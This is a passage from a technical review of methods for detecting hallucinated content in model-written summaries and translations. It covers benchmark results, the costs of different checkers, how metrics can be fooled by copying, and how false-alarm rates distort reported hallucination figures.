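Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, combine a second model with the kind of internal signals discussed in the previous section. Their main aim is to train small models to write faithful summaries, but they also built a detector. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters processes the source and the summary, and a program records two things for each summary token:

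- the probability of the token at every layer of the network
- how much attention each head pays to the source compared with the summary so far

The program averages these values over the summary. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights and adds up the values, then gives the whole summary a yes-or-no label. The researchers trained the classifier on 2,379 responses from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models.

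On summaries by such models, the detector had an F1 of 0.44 to 0.45, close to prompted GPT-4-turbo's 0.47, but only about three in ten of the detector's flags were correct. Like Onyshchuk and colleagues' detector, it uses signals from a different model than the one that wrote the summary.

### Large models as judges

A large language model can judge faithfulness without special training. Researchers usually give it the source and a claim and ask whether the source supports the claim. Lakara and colleagues had GPT-4o split a summary into single statements and then judge each one. The score is the share of faithful statements, so a summary with one unsupported statement out of four gets 0.75.

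Splitting claims makes errors easier to locate but requires more calls to the model. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 facts, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. *MiniCheck* found that splitting claims before checking them doubled the cost of using GPT-4 but improved its balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points.

The main advantage of small checkers is their price. The table converts costs reported in the *MiniCheck* and *FaithLens* papers to dollars per 1,000 claims.

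| Checker | Cost per 1,000 claims | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $8.20 | 2024 |
| MiniCheck | $0.02 | 2024 |
| GPT-5.2 | $12.75 | 2025 |
| o3 | $7.30 | 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | $1.00 | 2025 |
| FaithLens | $0.08 | 2025 |

The two papers used different claims and documents, so comparisons within the same year are safer. In both, the small checker was about as accurate as the best large model tested but cost over 100 times less. However, the small checkers depend on large models for their training data, so they may inherit some of those models' mistakes.

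Large judges can also label summaries for testing other detectors. Lakara and colleagues had each of their Qwen models write 100 summaries, and counted a summary as hallucinated if GPT-4o scored it below 0.9. They then tested how well each model's internal signals could detect its hallucinations. F1 fell from 0.81 for the smallest model to 0.68 and 0.56 for the larger ones, and they concluded that more faithful models make errors that are harder to detect.

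The different hallucination rates explain much of this decline. GPT-4o labelled 76, 52 and 31 of the 100 summaries as hallucinated, so flagging every summary would have given F1 scores of 0.86, 0.68 and 0.47. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the same results, does not decline steadily: it is about 77%, 61% and 67%. Because GPT-4o produced the labels, these figures measure agreement with another model, not with people.

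## Tests of detectors against human judgement

Maynez and colleagues tested several automatic scores on their annotated XSum summaries. The table gives Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of the same summaries agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Score | Compares the summary with | Correlation with "faithful" | Correlation with "factual" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | the article | 0.431 | 0.264 |
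| ROUGE-1 | the reference | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | the reference | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | the article | 0.044 | 0.027 |

BERTScore works like ROUGE but matches words by the similarity of their vectors, so a synonym can count.

Entailment did best, but the classifier was lenient. It accepted 41.8% of BertS2S's summaries, while the annotators found only 26.9% faithful.

The question-answering score was almost useless. The program generated only about 1.5 questions per summary, and many of them missed the error. For example, annotators found an error in a summary that said Leeds United had come from two goals down to beat Huddersfield. The only question generated was which team Leeds had beaten, and the article and the summary gave the same answer.

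ROUGE and BERTScore reward similarity to the reference, and most XSum references contain hallucinations, so a summary can score higher by including the same unsupported detail. Among the three systems without pretraining, the ROUGE-1 ranking was the reverse of the faithfulness ranking. TranS2S had the highest ROUGE-1 score (32.3) and the fewest faithful summaries (20.7%), while PtGen had the lowest score (30.0) and the most faithful summaries (24.7%). The differences in ROUGE were not statistically significant, so the reversal may be chance, but ROUGE did not help to choose between these systems.

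Choosing summaries for faithfulness can lower ROUGE. For each article, Maynez and colleagues picked the summary with the highest entailment probability from the four systems' outputs. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% for BertS2S alone to 31.5%, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9. Some of that drop comes from using summaries by weaker systems.

### AggreFact: older and newer summarizers

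A detector can do well on a test set because the errors in it are easy to find. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, examined this with AggreFact, a benchmark that pools nine sets of human-annotated summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles. They divided the summaries by the model that wrote them:

- *older models*, such as PtGen
- *early Transformers*, such as BertS2S and GPT-2
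- *pretrained summarizers*, namely BART, T5 and PEGASUS

Older models generated 70% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries in the test set, and they often make obvious errors, such as repeating themselves. A detector's overall score therefore mostly measures how well it finds mistakes that newer models no longer make.

The table gives the balanced accuracy of six of the nine detectors. QAFactEval and QuestEval use questions and answers, and DAE checks whether the article entails each grammatical link between two words in the summary.

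| Detector | CNN/DailyMail, older | CNN/DailyMail, pretrained | XSum, older | XSum, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 56.1% |
| ChatGPT, asked for yes or no | 74.3% | 66.2% | 60.1% | 62.6% |
| DAE | 69.7% | 59.4% | not tested | 73.1% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 63.7% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

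On CNN/DailyMail, all nine detectors did worse on summaries by pretrained models, by 13 points on average. QAFactEval fell from first place to fifth, and QuestEval rose from last to third. The detectors showed no such drop on XSum, where DAE, which was trained on human annotations of XSum summaries, did best.

Even the ranking of detectors on summaries by pretrained models is unstable. These results use a separate threshold for each pooled dataset. When Tang and colleagues used a single threshold for the CNN/DailyMail summaries, SummaC-Conv fell from 70.3% to 61.0%, and QuestEval ranked first with 70.2%. One pooled dataset also contributes only 34 summaries by pretrained models, on which the detectors scored between 18% and 97%. The scores suggest that all 34 had the same label, in which case a detector can do well by always giving that label. Without these summaries, QuestEval would move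 from third to second in the table's second column.

Tang and colleagues also measured how many errors of each type the detectors found. In CNN/DailyMail summaries, all nine found invented noun phrases (extrinsic errors) more often than misused ones (intrinsic errors). SummaC-ZS, for instance, found 82% of extrinsic errors and 66% of intrinsic ones. The XSum results showed no consistent pattern. ChatGPT found about four in five of the unfaithful XSum summaries in this test, but its balanced accuracy implies that it also rejected about half of the faithful ones.

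The human labels are uncertain. The researchers found 100 summaries with conflicting labels in two datasets, nearly all in both FRANK and the 2020 XSum annotations, and chose the final labels themselves. The recorded error types also differ between datasets. In one, BART's errors on XSum are mainly intrinsic, while another has more extrinsic ones.

### LLM-AggreFact and the detectors of 2026

MiniCheck introduced the main current benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, in 2024. Its test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a document and a human label. Besides summaries, it includes answers to questions, Wikipedia sentences with their cited sources, and chatbot answers based on retrieved documents. A detector's overall score is the plain average of its balanced accuracy on the 11 datasets.

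Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger relative of MiniCheck, was an early leader. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, it outperformed much bigger models because of its carefully selected training data. By November 2026 the top five places belonged to "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of generating text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists these models' results along with those of Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which combines the answers of three commercial models and is sold by the company they founded.

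| Detector | Developer | Average of 11 | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Genstrata | 79.5% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5% | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0% | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7% | 65.5% | 77.9% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7% | 67.2% | 75.5% |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5% | 63.9% | 77.6% |

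The gap between the top two detectors is too small to rank them reliably. GauntletScore averages 79.51% and nimble-v4-max 79.45%, but the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.47% to 80.53%. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so missing one more of them would have lowered GauntletScore's overall average by 0.08 points and put it in second place.

The two AggreFact columns matter most for encoder-decoder models, since their sizes match AggreFact's test sets of summaries by BART, T5 and PEGASUS. On XSum, the best result has risen from DAE's 70.2% with a single threshold to 78.6%. On CNN/DailyMail, the five decision models score below the 70.2% that QuestEval, a much older method, reached in Tang and colleagues' test. That comparison favours QuestEval, because the researchers chose its threshold on similar summaries. The margins of error are also wide, since the set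 has only 57 unsupported claims. Still, there is little sign of progress on CNN/DailyMail except from GauntletScore, which found 33 of the 57. One of its three component models found only 21 alone. Many of the errors that model missed were single wrong details in a summary of several sentences, and GauntletScore checks each sentence separately.

Wrong labels may hide some of the progress. Si and colleagues cite a finding that 9.1% of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and HoVer, a similar dataset, are ambiguous and 6.6% have the wrong label. On cleaned versions of both, GPT-5.2 had an average macro-F1 of 86.1, almost the same as their own FaithLens, and MiniCheck had 80.7. These scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's, because the measure is different and removing ambiguous cases makes the test easier. But GPT-5.2 scored 87.9 on the cleaned AggreFact-CNN, which suggests that the labels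 cause at least some of the difficulty.

### How the choice of test material affects scores

*FaithBench* (2024) reports that detectors were only about 50% accurate on its summaries by ten large language models. The benchmark uses articles on which popular detectors often disagreed, so detectors may still be better than chance on ordinary summaries. When detectors split evenly over a summary, half of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy on it is 50% whatever the correct label is.

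Large models now do much better on FaithBench than the original detectors did. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini-high had the best balanced accuracy, 84.0%, ahead of GPT-4o with 79.5% and Llama-3.3-70B with 77.5%. A majority vote of GPT-4o and two open models reached 80.7%. The prompts included human-annotated examples of hallucinations, which the original detectors did not have. The benchmark also has only 75 articles.

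Test material can also make detectors look better than they are. *PARALLAX* (2026) examined detectors for decoder-only models. Many of these detectors use the model's internal signals. In some benchmarks, the model processes prewritten answers instead of generating its own. This raised the AUROC by up to 0.43 on four of six widely used collections, and most established detectors fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for it. Two classifiers trained on the model's internal states still reached 0.91 on one collection, but every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a harder collection.

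### How detectors can be fooled

A summarizer can get a perfect entailment score by copying the first sentence of the article, since a text always entails its own sentences. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend using entailment together with a score that compares the summary with a reference. ROUGE would penalize this copying on XSum but not on CNN/DailyMail, where copying the article's opening scores nearly as well as BART.

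Trained detectors may also reward copying. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) compared two detectors with *density*, a measure of the length of the passages a summary copies from the article. They used human ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries by 16 systems.

| Detector | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
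|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Density matched the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC did. Copied text is usually faithful, so any good detector should correlate with density to some extent. This result alone therefore does not prove that the detectors rely on copying.

A second test gives stronger evidence. The researchers compared pairs of systems to see how often each score ranked the one that people had rated more faithful above the other. They then repeated the test with only the systems that were rated above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness and copied relatively little.

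| Score | All pairs | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Detector trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

When the systems can't be distinguished by how much they copy, all three existing scores do worse than chance. These systems are also closer in quality and so harder to rank, but that alone would move the results towards 50% rather than below it.

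The detector in the last row has two outputs, one for faithfulness and one for density. During training, the density output learns normally, but its error signal reaches the shared part of the network with the sign reversed, so the shared part learns to discard information about density. Its result of 59.2% is still modest, but it is over 20 points better than FactCC or DAE.

Scores for dialogue have similar weaknesses. USL-H, which rates the quality of a reply, had a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings on one dataset and 0.51 with the reply's length. On Wizard of Wikipedia, an entailment model trained to check replies against a passage had a correlation of 0.37 with human judgement and 0.51 with density. Word overlap with the passage correlated more strongly with human judgement than the entailment model did.

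Using a detector to choose the output creates a further problem, because selection favours any sentence that the detector wrongly accepts. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, used BART to generate several summaries of each CNN/DailyMail article and built a new one from the best sentences, chosen partly by a factuality score. These new summaries scored 97.7 on MiniCheck and 99.6 on FaithLens, while ROUGE and BERTScore fell. People also rated them as more consistent with the source, so at least part of the improvement is real. But scores this close to 100 leave almost no room to distinguish a good system from a better one.

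### Rare errors and false alarms

MiniCheck achieves a balanced accuracy of 69.9% on AggreFact-CNN, according to Onyshchuk and colleagues. Only 10.2% of the summaries in that test set are unfaithful, so false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones.

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 such summaries, of which 102 are unfaithful, and is right 70% of the time on each class:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
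|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 71 | 31 | 102 |
| Faithful | 269 | 629 | 898 |
| Total | 341 | 659 | 1,000 |

The counts are rounded, so they do not all add up exactly. Only 21% of the summaries the detector flags are unfaithful. It still helps a little, because 4.6% of the summaries it accepts are unfaithful, compared with 10.2% overall.

Detectors with about the same balanced accuracy can behave very differently. The next table applies the error rates Hobbs and Hinson measured on AggreFact-CNN to the same 1,000 summaries. "Reader A" is one of the commercial models inside GauntletScore, used alone.

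| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Flagged | Flags that are correct | Unfaithful summaries missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed detector | 70.0% | 341 | 21% | 31 |
| Reader A | 67.1% | 61 | 62% | 64 |
| GauntletScore | 76.5% | 104 | 57% | 43 |

Reader A has a slightly lower balanced accuracy than the assumed detector, but its flags are three times as likely to be correct. It achieves this by accepting almost all summaries, including most of the unfaithful ones. Which detector is better depends on whether missing an error is worse than making an unnecessary check.

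The rarer hallucinations are, the more of a detector's flags can be wrong even when its balanced accuracy is high. In *HalluPeer* (2026), experts found hallucinations in only 20 of 1,161 scientific peer reviews. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B found all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so 93% of its flags were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the others, or about three reviews. Their balanced accuracies were nevertheless close, at 89% and 92%.

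#### Correcting the rate

The assumed detector flags 34% of the summaries, more than three times the true rate of 10%. If its error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered. *Sensitivity* is the share of unfaithful summaries that a detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of faithful ones that it accepts. With a true rate of $p$, the expected flag rate is

$$f = \text{sensitivity} \cdot p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)$$

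and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example this is (0.341 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.7 − 1), or about 10%.

The correction fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to one, because such a detector flags faithful and unfaithful summaries equally often and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is only slightly above one, small chance variations in the flag rate cause large errors in the corrected rate. Even in the example, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate runs from about 3% to 18%. People could estimate the rate just as precisely by labelling about 65 randomly chosen summaries.

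Using error rates measured on different material is a bigger danger. If the detector's specificity on the new summaries were 75% instead of 70%, it would flag 29.6% of them. The formula, still using 70%, would estimate the true rate as −1%. AggreFact shows that error rates can differ by more than five percentage points between groups of summarizers, so they need to come from human labels on the same kind of output.

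Published hallucination rates are often not corrected for the detector's errors. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard by the company Vectara, which counts hallucinations in summaries with its own detector. In October 2026 the leaderboard listed rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and 5.6% for the older GPT-4.1. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of faithful summaries would give a 5% rate to a model that never hallucinated.

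### Ranking systems and labelling tokens

A detector with many false alarms can still rank systems correctly. In the example above, the flag rate is 34% for a system with a true rate of 10% and 38% for one with a true rate of 20%. The order is right, although the difference is 4 percentage points instead of 10.

Comparing two systems by the share of their summaries that a detector flags requires the detector to have the same error rates on both. Suppose one system copies a lot and 10% of its summaries are unfaithful, while another paraphrases more and 8% of its summaries are unfaithful. The detector catches 70% of the unfaithful summaries from each system, but it accepts 80% of the first system's faithful summaries and only 70% of the second's. It then flags 25% of the first system's summaries and 33% of the second's, so the second system looks worse even though it is more faithful. This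 could happen with detectors that favor copied text.

Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the share of tokens their detector flagged as hallucinated and the share people marked, across six sets of outputs. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from these shares and the detector's F1 scores.

| Outputs | Marked by people | Flagged by the detector | Flags that were correct | Hallucinated tokens found |
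|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Transformer | 18.1% | 18.6% | 65% | 67% |
| Translation, mBART | 11.1% | 8.0% | 50% | 36% |
| Summaries, PtGen | 46.1% | 57.2% | 57% | 71% |
| Summaries, TConvS2S | 52.9% | 57.7% | 63% | 69% |
| Summaries, TranS2S | 46.7% | 55.8% | 57% | 68% |
| Summaries, BertS2S | 37.5% | 48.8% | 49% | 64% |

Much of the correlation comes from the large gap between translations and summaries, which even a crude detector could find. Among the four summarizers alone, the correlation is 0.92, but four systems are too few for a reliable figure. The detector correctly puts BertS2S first, but it reverses the order of PtGen and TranS2S, which are very close. PtGen and TConvS2S differ by 6.8 points in the human count but only 0.5 points in the detector's.

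A detector can estimate the overall hallucination rate almost correctly while mislabelling many tokens, because false alarms and misses cancel out. For the Transformer's translations, the estimated rate is half a percentage point too high, yet in every 100 tokens the detector wrongly flags six or seven and misses six of the 18 that are hallucinated. For mBART, the rate is off by three points, but half of the flags are wrong and the detector misses nearly two thirds of the hallucinated tokens. The estimated rates are accurate enough to show that mBART hallucinates less than the Transformer, but the flags are a poor guide to which words in mBART's translations are hallucinated.
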